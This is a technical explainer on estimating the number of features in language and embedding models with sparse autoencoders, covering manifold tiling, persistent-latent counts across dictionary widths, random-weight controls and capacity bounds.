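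Some concepts vary continuously. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that Llama-3.1-8B's activations for days, years, colours and temperatures lie on smooth, often curved shapes called manifolds. When they gradually moved an activation from one value to the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's output probabilities also changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the shape.

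In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. Each latent learned to fire on one arc, and the arcs became shorter with more latents. Covering a manifold with local latents like this is called tiling. Adding latents kept lowering the loss slightly until the circle had dozens of them.

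The sparsity penalty explains the gain. With four evenly spaced latents, reconstructing a point midway between two of them requires both to fire at 0.71, for a total activation of 1.41. With eight latents, one matches that point exactly, so the total activation is 1. The values in the table are for evenly spaced latents and exact reconstruction.

| Latents on the circle | Cosine between neighbours | Highest total activation | Lowest MCS for any other direction on the circle |
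|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| 24 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 0.99 |

The last column shows a problem for the estimate. Once a wider dictionary has eight latents on the circle, any latent that another SAE places there has a match above 0.9, even if the two SAEs learned different directions. One-to-one matching doesn't prevent this as long as the wider dictionary has more latents on the circle than the other SAE. The matched count therefore rises with each latent placed on the circle, although there is only one circle.

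Manifolds with more dimensions are harder to cover. If 100 latents are placed at random on a sphere in eight dimensions, a new direction on the sphere has an MCS of just under 0.8 on average. Latents with such directions would pass a threshold of 0.7 and mostly fail one of 0.9. Their scores would fill the gap between the two peaks that a histogram would otherwise show.

### How many features a wide dictionary can miss

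Latents that tile a manifold are not available for rarer features. Michaud and colleagues model this as a budget problem, adapting a model of how neural networks divide their capacity from *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), by Ari Brill. If feature $i$ has frequency $p_i$ and receives $n_i$ of the $N$ latents, the expected loss is

$$\sum_i p_i\,L(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

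where $L(n)$ is the loss on one feature when it has $n$ latents. The sum is valid only if each latent serves a single feature and the features lie in perpendicular subspaces, so the model leaves out absorption and superposition.

If every feature is a single direction, a second latent for the same feature is useless, so the best choice is to give one latent to each of the $N$ most common features. The number of features discovered, $D(N)$, then equals $N$. For continuous features, Michaud and colleagues assume $L(n) \propto n^{-\beta}$, where a small $\beta$ means the loss falls slowly as latents are added. They also assume $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. Their $\alpha$ is one less than the exponent that Peng and colleagues call $\alpha$, so 0.5 here corresponds to 1.5 in the recovery theorem.

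At the best allocation, one more latent must lower the total loss by the same amount wherever it goes. This makes $p_i\,n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$ the same for every feature, which gives

$$n_i \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

The SAE discovers features down to the rank where $n_i$ falls to about 1. If $\beta$ is less than $\alpha$, then $\gamma$ is above 1 and the most common feature keeps a fixed share of the latents however wide the dictionary becomes. Its share is then proportional to $N$, and $n_i$ reaches 1 at a rank proportional to $N^{1/\gamma}$, so

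$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

If $\alpha$ is less than $\beta$, discovery keeps up and $D(N)$ grows in proportion to $N$.

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the exponent is 0.7. An SAE with a million latents would discover roughly 7,500 features and use about a third of its latents for the most common one. Making it 100 times wider would multiply the number of features discovered by only 25.

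A single manifold can inflate the matched count far above the number of features found. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which the most common feature was continuous, the rest were single directions, and $\alpha$ was 0.5. With 100 million latents, the simulated SAE discovered 3 million features, leaving 97 million latents for the manifold. That many latents would cover even a sphere in eight dimensions so densely that nearly all of them would have a match above 0.99 in another such SAE. The matched count would be close to 100 million, over 30 times the number of features found.

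### Whether real SAEs do this

The answer depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which are not known for any real network. Michaud and colleagues measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05 for hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions. To estimate $\alpha$, they sorted the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by firing frequency and found that frequency fell with rank to the power −0.74 in one and −0.57 in the other. Their definition sets this exponent to $-(1+\alpha)$, which gives an $\alpha$ between about −0.4 and −0.3, although they report about 0.5 to 0.7. Taken at face value, the negative $\alpha$ would put these SAEs in the harmless case. But the measurement is weak evidence in either direction, because tiling would change the frequencies by splitting one common feature into many rarer latents.

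They also considered the exponents of neural scaling laws, which describe how a language model's loss falls as the model grows. If these reflect feature frequencies, $\alpha$ could be 0.07 or 0.34, both above 0.05. Making an SAE 100 times wider would multiply the number of discovered features by about 92 if $\alpha$ is 0.07 and by about 37 if it is 0.34.

The best counter-evidence comes from manifolds whose points vary in strength (distance from the centre) as well as position. When Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs on points at distances between 0.5 and 2, instead of exactly 1, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension for both types. The SAEs had probably learned a set of axes, with one latent for each end of each axis. A likely reason is that a latent with a fixed threshold can't pick out a fixed arc when strength varies. With a threshold of 0.45,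 a latent fires within 26 degrees of its direction at distance 0.5, but within 77 degrees at distance 2.

Features in real networks probably vary in strength, and Michaud and colleagues consider this the strongest argument against runaway tiling. A circle would then add four latents to the matched count, which is a limited error. But if the circle has no preferred orientation, a second SAE could learn the same four latents rotated by any angle, and all four would match above 0.9 only about 57% of the time, even with more data.

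Results on Llama-3.1-8B lie between the two extremes. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on one layer and found that reconstructing each manifold took well more latents than the manifold's dimension, with many of the latents overlapping. For years, most SAEs had some latents that fired on years ten apart, tracking the last digit, and others that tracked the decade. These SAEs clearly use more than a minimal set of axes. However, the dictionaries came in only two widths, one twice the other, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly the number of latents per manifold grows with width.

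The sparsity level $k$ also affects how SAEs represent continuous features. Bhalla and colleagues planted 48 manifolds in 128 dimensions, with four active per input, and trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents. A small group of latents represented each manifold best when $k$ was close to four. At higher $k$, many redundant latents fired on each point. Raising $k$ to bring back absorbed general latents may therefore add redundant ones where features are continuous.

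Michaud and colleagues leave open which regime real SAEs are in. The correct count is also unclear. Peng and colleagues selected twelve latents related to months and found that the activations of these latents alone reproduced the shape that dates form in an embedding model. They argue that such a shape can arise from separate features that tend to be active together. Depending on how a feature is defined, the calendar could count as one manifold, two dimensions or twelve features. Because they chose the latents by inspection, the result shows that a count of twelve is possible but doesn't establish that it is correct.

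### Telling the cases apart

The agreement curve alone can't distinguish between these explanations, so the next table adds the data check and the cosine similarity between each latent and its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary.

| Case | Matched count as width grows | More data at the same width | Nearest neighbours within one dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features found | Levels off at $G$ | No change | Mostly far apart |
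| Too little data for rare features | Levels off below $G$ | Count rises | Mostly far apart |
| Long tail, enough data | Keeps rising | Little change | Mostly far apart |
| Tiled manifolds | Keeps rising | Little change | Close, and closer at larger widths |
| Manifolds represented by axes | Levels off at about two latents per dimension | Little change | Mostly far apart |

The data check works best at a width well above the plateau, where the SAE has spare latents for new features. In the worked example, increasing the number of inputs from 10 million to 40 million would raise the number of matched latents in a 10,000-latent SAE from 1,000 to 4,000. A 1,000-latent SAE would show no change.

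Michaud and colleagues tried the nearest-neighbour check on Gemma Scope and found few latents with a very close neighbour. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine above 0.97, but when they examined these in a dictionary of about 262,000 latents, every such neighbour was dead. In an SAE with 7,680 latents trained on the image model Inception-v1, a meaningful fraction had very close neighbours, though these could be duplicates. Comparing activations would help tell duplicates from tiles, because duplicates fire on the same inputs while tiles fire on adjacent parts of the manifold. Discrete features that split can also have close neighbours, but their cosines should stop rising once each variant has its own latent.

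The Gemma Scope result is good evidence against dense tiling of circles and other simple curves, but much weaker evidence against tiling in more dimensions. If 10,000 latents lie at random on a sphere in eight dimensions, the cosine similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour is typically only about 0.94.

Latents with low cosine similarity can also belong to the same manifold. Bhalla and colleagues took the three most relevant latents for each of three manifolds and tested which measures grouped them correctly. Cosine similarity failed, while measures based on which latents fire together, or avoid firing together, gave the clearest groups. The test involved only nine latents, but cosine similarity can fail more generally because latents that serve as axes of the same manifold can be perpendicular. If many matched latents fall into such groups, the researcher should report the number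 of groups alongside the number of latents.

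## What the estimate gives on language models

Researchers have tried the estimate, or parts of it, on models ranging from a transformer with a 16-dimensional residual stream to embedding models with vectors of up to 4,096 dimensions. They obtained a range for $G$ on the smallest model, but at best lower bounds on the larger ones.

### A layer with 64 neurons

In early 2023, Sharkey and colleagues trained a six-layer language model whose residual stream had only 16 dimensions, then trained SAEs on the 64 neurons of its third layer. The plots of agreement and dead latents looked much like those for planted features. The researchers very tentatively estimated that the layer had between 512 and 1,024 features, or 8 to 16 per neuron.

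This is the closest that Conjecture's method has come to success on a language model. Both signals behaved roughly as they had on data with a known answer, and the estimate has an upper limit as well as a lower one. As separate evidence, Sharkey and colleagues looked at the text that most strongly activated individual latents, labelled a subset by hand, and estimated that about 600 latents were easy to label. One fired on the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", and another on commas after numbers.

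The labels only weakly support the published estimate of 600. Sharkey and colleagues marked six of 31 randomly chosen latents as certainly or possibly polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things, and one as possibly broken or dead. Another five labels combine words with little in common, such as "parking" and "Im". The remaining 19 latents make up 61% of the sample. The latents' index numbers run up to 984, which suggests a dictionary of 1,024 latents, and 61% of 1,024 is about 630. That is close to 600, but with a sample of 31, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 450 to 780.

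A larger sample wouldn't show which dictionary width is right. On the language model Pythia-70M, Huben and colleagues found that interpretability scores were consistent across dictionary sizes. If 61% of latents were easy to label at every width, a dictionary twice as wide would yield twice as many labels. Some labels may also describe parts of the same feature. For example, three of the 31 concern the word "score" or upvotes on a forum.

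The resemblance to planted data could also come from the set-up. Sharkey and colleagues planted 512 features in 64 dimensions, and the layer also had 64 neurons. If SAEs trained on 64-dimensional data tended to agree best at around 512 to 1,024 latents whatever the true count, the two sets of plots would look alike and the estimate would be meaningless. Planting 2,048 features in 64 dimensions and checking that the estimate changes would rule this out. Sharkey and colleagues left testing larger planted counts, validating the features and studying larger language models as next steps.

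Chance agreement is high in so few dimensions. The formula for random directions gives unrelated latents a score of about 0.42 against a dictionary of 2,048 latents and 0.46 against one of 8,192. In results from a few months later, on the transformer with a 32-dimensional residual stream, the number of recurring directions was still rising with width at 4,096 latents, the largest width that could be compared with a wider dictionary.

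### The figure of 100,000 features

The language model in Conjecture's original 2022 post was larger, with 31 million parameters, six layers and a 256-dimensional residual stream. Conjecture trained it on Wikipedia text and then trained SAEs with up to 102,400 latents on its neurons. No dead latents appeared at any width, and mean agreement never exceeded about 0.4.

Taken at face value, the absence of dead latents means that the layer had more than 100,000 features, or about 400 per dimension of the residual stream. Conjecture called this "very weak, tentative evidence", but argued that such a number was at least possible because the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension. The size of the model's vocabulary was also of the same order of magnitude as the number of features.

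An agreement of 0.4 is low but above chance. If the layer had the usual four neurons per residual dimension, it had 1,024 in total, and random directions would score at most about 0.14. If every latent either had an exact counterpart or scored at chance, about 30% would have counterparts, but the mean alone isn't enough to show that the latents split this way. Agreement was highest along a faint band of widths and penalties, like the one for planted features, but Conjecture couldn't tell whether the band ended within the range it had tested.

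Conjecture listed several possible reasons why the language model behaved unlike the planted data:

- The dictionaries were still too narrow.
- The latents' directions had not converged, although the losses nearly had.
- The model had no consistent true features, or each feature was a spread of directions.
- The activations contained noise, which the planted data did not.
- Neuron activations are mostly positive, while the planted directions had negative components too.
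- The planted data had only two features per dimension.
- The planted features had unrealistic correlations, or varied too little in how common they were.

Only the first explanation requires more than 100,000 features. Noise, for example, could keep surplus latents alive in a dictionary that is too wide.

Later evidence suggests that the training explains the absence of dead latents. The SAEs were probably undertrained, and the divided penalty made the same coefficient 200 times weaker at 102,400 latents than at 512. The absence of dead latents is therefore weak evidence about $G$. Sharkey later regretted giving a specific number because many people had read too much into it despite the caveats. Sharkey also thought the features SAEs learn are probably too granular, in which case even a well-trained series of SAEs would overestimate how many features the network uses.

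### Persistent latents in two embedding models

The largest test so far dates from October 2026. It used the nine widths (512 to 131,072 latents) at which Peng and colleagues saw general latents disappear and return. The training data were about 90 million texts from 13 datasets, including search questions and Wikipedia passages in many languages. The two embedding models were gemini-embedding-2 (3,072 dimensions) and llama-embed-nemotron-8b (4,096 dimensions). Peng and colleagues counted persistent latents, using one-to-one matches above 0.7, instead of looking for a peak in mean agreement.

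Peng and colleagues' theory gives a reason to expect a definite count. They assume that every embedding is an exact sum of at most $K$ out of $G$ features, that the features' directions don't overlap too much, that every combination of $K$ features occurs, and that feature strengths vary freely. Under these assumptions, they proved that no other dictionary can describe every embedding exactly with fewer than $K$ active latents. A dictionary with fewer than $G$ latents would need at least $2K$ active ones on some inputs.

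The theorem doesn't cover the earlier example with colours and shapes, where the strengths are fixed. Real texts don't contain every combination of features, so it is uncertain how far the theorem applies to them.

Peng and colleagues give a table of exact persistent counts for three widths. The main runs used $k = 32$ at widths 512 and 4,096, and $k = 64$ at width 32,768. The table also includes a control in which they retrained these dictionaries with $k = 128$.

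| Width | Wider dictionaries compared | Gemini, main run | Gemini, $k = 128$ | Nemotron, main run | Nemotron, $k = 128$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 303 | 221 | 259 | 210 |
| 4,096 | 5 | 2,974 | 2,405 | 2,841 | 2,607 |
| 32,768 | 2 | 15,881 | 12,893 | 12,750 | 13,609 |

At 4,096 latents, 73% of the Gemini directions and 69% of the Nemotron directions persisted, which is strong evidence that wider dictionaries keep most of what narrower ones learn. But the count has not levelled off. In the main runs, it grew by a factor of 5.3 for Gemini and 4.5 for Nemotron when the width grew eightfold, from 4,096 to 32,768. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, an earlier version of the paper, also describes a growing set of stable features.

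The number of comparisons falls as dictionaries get wider, which makes the growth look faster than it is. A latent in the 4,096-latent dictionary needs a match in five wider ones, while a latent at 32,768 needs a match in only two. If a latent at 32,768 has the same chance of a match in every comparison, and misses are independent, the Gemini share of 48% implies a chance of about 70% per comparison. Requiring five matches would then cut the count at that width to about 5,400 for Gemini and 3,100 for Nemotron.

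Misses aren't independent in practice, so the true reduction would be smaller. Still, the easier test could account for much of the growth, especially for Nemotron, where the count at width 4,096 was already 2,841. Counting matches in the 131,072-latent dictionary alone would apply the same test to every width.

Changes in $k$ did not cause the rise. Peng and colleagues used $k = 128$ for the narrower dictionary at all three widths, and the count still grew more than fivefold between 4,096 and 32,768 for both models. The control isn't fully even, because they left the wider dictionaries at their original $k$. At 32,768, though, both wider dictionaries also had $k = 128$, so those two figures come from comparisons at equal sparsity.

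The count is also repeatable. With a different random seed, the Gemini dictionaries had 293, 2,979 and 15,998 persistent latents, all within about 3% of the original counts. The latents themselves were less consistent, with only 54.5% matching between seeds at width 32,768. A repeatable count doesn't have to equal $G$, because a data limit would also recur with every seed.

### What may limit the persistent count

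The wide dictionaries may have had too little data. Ninety million texts provide fewer than 700 distinct vectors per latent at width 131,072, compared with the 1,200 to 2,400 that Koriagin and colleagues found useful on language models. The latents that did not persist were mostly rare. At widths from 16,384 to 65,536, a randomly chosen persistent latent had an 80% to 92% chance of firing more often than a randomly chosen non-persistent one. The recovery theorem predicts that common features persist, but a shortage of examples would produce the same pattern.

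Dead latents may be a sign of a limit on the number of features in the Gemini model. At width 131,072, many latents stayed dead under the usual training, so Peng and colleagues made the auxiliary loss that revives them four times as strong and trained for twice as many steps. If the latents died because the dictionary had run out of features, $G$ would lie between 65,536 and 131,072. However, the Nemotron dictionary of the same width used the ordinary auxiliary loss. Testing this explanation would require a series of dictionaries trained without any revival method.

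Real embeddings also fit the theory less well than planted features do. When Peng and colleagues planted 4,096 features without a hierarchy, 94% to 96% of latents persisted by activation, even with a stricter threshold of 0.8. In the embedding models, only 60% to 66% persisted at width 4,096 with a threshold of 0.7. The other latents could represent rare features, mix several features or match no feature, and the persistent count doesn't distinguish between these cases.

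Even a complete count would include features at several levels of detail. In the widest Gemini dictionary, Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs in which one latent usually fires whenever a more specific one does. One chain runs from food to potatoes to hash browns, and another from music to jazz to John Coltrane. Each level adds to the total, so the total is the number a researcher is looking for only if they want to count "cheese" and "Cheddar" as separate features.

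The results don't apply directly to ordinary language models. Unlike an embedding model, a next-token predictor computes a vector for every token at every layer, and later layers use these vectors to predict the next token. The model may need features for grammar, position or intermediate steps that a summary of a text can leave out.

Evidence from language models is less direct. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* reports entirely new latents in wider dictionaries for GPT-2 and Pythia-410M. This is consistent with a rising count, but the paper doesn't measure how many latents persist across the whole series of widths. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that SAEs reliably recover its proposed basic units only above a critical capacity. Such a threshold would be consistent with a definite number of units, but it marks the capacity at which recovery becomes reliable, not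 the capacity at which new units stop appearing.

### Dictionaries trained on different texts

An estimate of $G$ should describe the network and not just one collection of texts. To test this, Peng and colleagues trained five dictionaries of 16,384 latents for each embedding model. They trained one on the full collection. For the other four, they removed the largest multilingual dataset, split the rest in half in two ways, by whether a dataset drew on Wikipedia and at random, and trained one dictionary on each half.

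Between 26% and 59% of latents (roughly 4,300 to 9,700) had a match in a dictionary trained on different data. For comparison, Peng and colleagues also matched the directions found by principal component analysis (PCA) on the same texts. At most 15% of those directions matched, and the median was 1%.

PCA is a weak baseline. Its directions must be perpendicular, and it chooses them by how much variance they explain, so a modest change in the mix of topics can rotate many of them at once. The comparison shows that SAE directions depend less on the data than PCA directions do. Overlap between datasets probably also increased agreement, since eight of the ten pairs of training sets had texts from a common source. A control with different seeds at this width would show how much disagreement comes from the data and how much from training.

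The unmatched latents matter for the estimate because a dictionary can learn only features that occur in its training data. If two datasets each yield 10,000 real features and share 5,000 of them, the network represents at least 15,000. A matched count that levels off on one dataset therefore covers only the features that occur in that dataset. Repeating the series on a broader dataset would show whether the count levels off at a different number.

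Some latents recur across networks. Peng and colleagues compared the widest Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries by activation, because directions in two different spaces can't be compared. About 11,000 pairs of latents had a correlation of at least 0.7, and 27,000 had one of at least 0.5. The shared latents included ones for trade tariffs, mechanical bearings and comments in source code. These matches are unlikely to be accidents of training because the networks were developed separately, but both were trained on the same texts.

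### A control with random weights

A latent can recur because of structure in the text, even if the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In some copies they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens.

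SAEs on trained and random networks got broadly similar scores on standard quality measures and on a test in which a language model described when a latent fires, then had to recognize correctly marked examples. Heap and colleagues also ran trained networks with a new random vector for each token, which removes any consistent link between a word and its activations. SAEs on these networks behaved much less like SAEs on the ordinary trained networks.

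One measure, token specificity, did separate trained networks from random ones. Latents from random networks tended to fire on one or a few tokens at every layer, while latents from trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Several of the hand labels from the 64-neuron layer describe single tokens, such as the "'t" in contractions, and easy labels like these don't show that a network has learned the feature.

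A short calculation explains how a random layer could still give a clear feature count. Suppose its input is $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are feature directions and $z$ contains a few nonzero strengths. If the layer multiplies the input by a random matrix $W$, its output is

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The output has the same features, active on the same inputs, but their directions are now those in $WD$. An SAE might therefore find the same $G$ before and after the layer, even though the layer has learned nothing. Because of the ReLU, this holds only approximately. In a small example by Heap and colleagues, with three features in two dimensions, a random network with a ReLU preserved the sparse structure and even made it look sharper.

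Heap and colleagues didn't compare dictionaries with one another, so their results don't show whether agreement between dictionaries has the same weakness. In the earlier comparison of trained and random versions of GPT-2, far fewer latents recurred across seeds in the random version, which is encouraging. To check an estimate of $G$ in the same way, a researcher would need to run the whole series of widths on both the trained and the random network. If both counts levelled off at the same number, the estimate would probably describe the text.

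The choice of random network also matters. On several measures, copies with randomized weights resembled the trained network more closely than the untrained network did. A random network whose weights match the trained weights in size is therefore the stricter control.

### How many features could fit

Capacity bounds limit $G$ without training any dictionaries. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, asked how many neurons a layer needs to hold $G$ features if at most $k$ are active at once. They require that a linear probe, the dot product of the activation vector with a fixed vector $b_i$, can recover each feature's strength to within an error $\epsilon$. The probe for feature $i$ measures

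$$b_i \cdot x = a_i\,(b_i \cdot f_i) + \sum_{j \ne i} a_j\,(b_i \cdot f_j)$$

The sum on the right is interference from other features. If strengths are at most 1 and every $b_i \cdot f_j$ is smaller than $\epsilon/k$ in absolute value, the interference from $k$ active features stays below $\epsilon$. Random directions can achieve this, and for a fixed $\epsilon$ the number of neurons that suffices is

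$$d = O(k^2 \log G)$$

Because $d$ grows only with the logarithm of $G$, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Garg and colleagues also proved that a layer needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{G}{k}$$

neurons. With fewer, every large group of features contains a pair that interferes, and there are so many such pairs that some probe must receive more interference than the error allows. Adding a bias and an activation function to the probe, as an SAE's encoder does, doesn't raise the capacity much. More complicated nonlinear decoding would need only about $k \log(G/k)$ neurons.

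The number of features that fit depends heavily on $k$. For random directions in 4,096 dimensions and an error of 0.5, a standard bound guarantees room for

$$G \approx e^{d\epsilon^2/4k^2}$$

features. This is about 2 trillion with three active features, 9 million with four and 28,000 with five. With ten, the formula guarantees fewer features than dimensions. It assumes the worst case, in which all the interference has the same sign, whereas on typical inputs much of it cancels. A real layer can therefore hold more, but nobody knows the true L0 of a language model well enough to turn capacity into a useful limit. A network may also use far less than its capacity.

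Garg and colleagues also show that different features can have very similar directions and still be easy to read, as long as each probe is nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other features. Merging latents with a cosine similarity above 0.7 could therefore combine features that the network keeps separate, which would make the count too low.

### Whether any dictionary has been wide enough

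Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume in their benchmark that SAEs on large language models are always narrower than the number of true features. They estimate that their planted directions overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. The billion is a measure of this overlap and isn't an estimate of how many features that model has.

The assumption is plausible for large models, since the number of live latents showed no sign of levelling off even in Anthropic's dictionary with 34 million latents. It is less secure for small models. If the estimate for the 64-neuron layer is right, 1,024 latents were enough for that layer. In one layer of Pythia-160M, the number of latents that recur across seeds almost levelled off at about 20,000.

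If the assumption holds for large models, their agreement curves so far cover only widths below $G$, so any peak in them must have another cause. Series with wider dictionaries would test this, but the field's priorities are changing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's team has moved from trying to understand networks completely, by decomposing them into interpretable components, towards work likely to help AI safety within 18 months.
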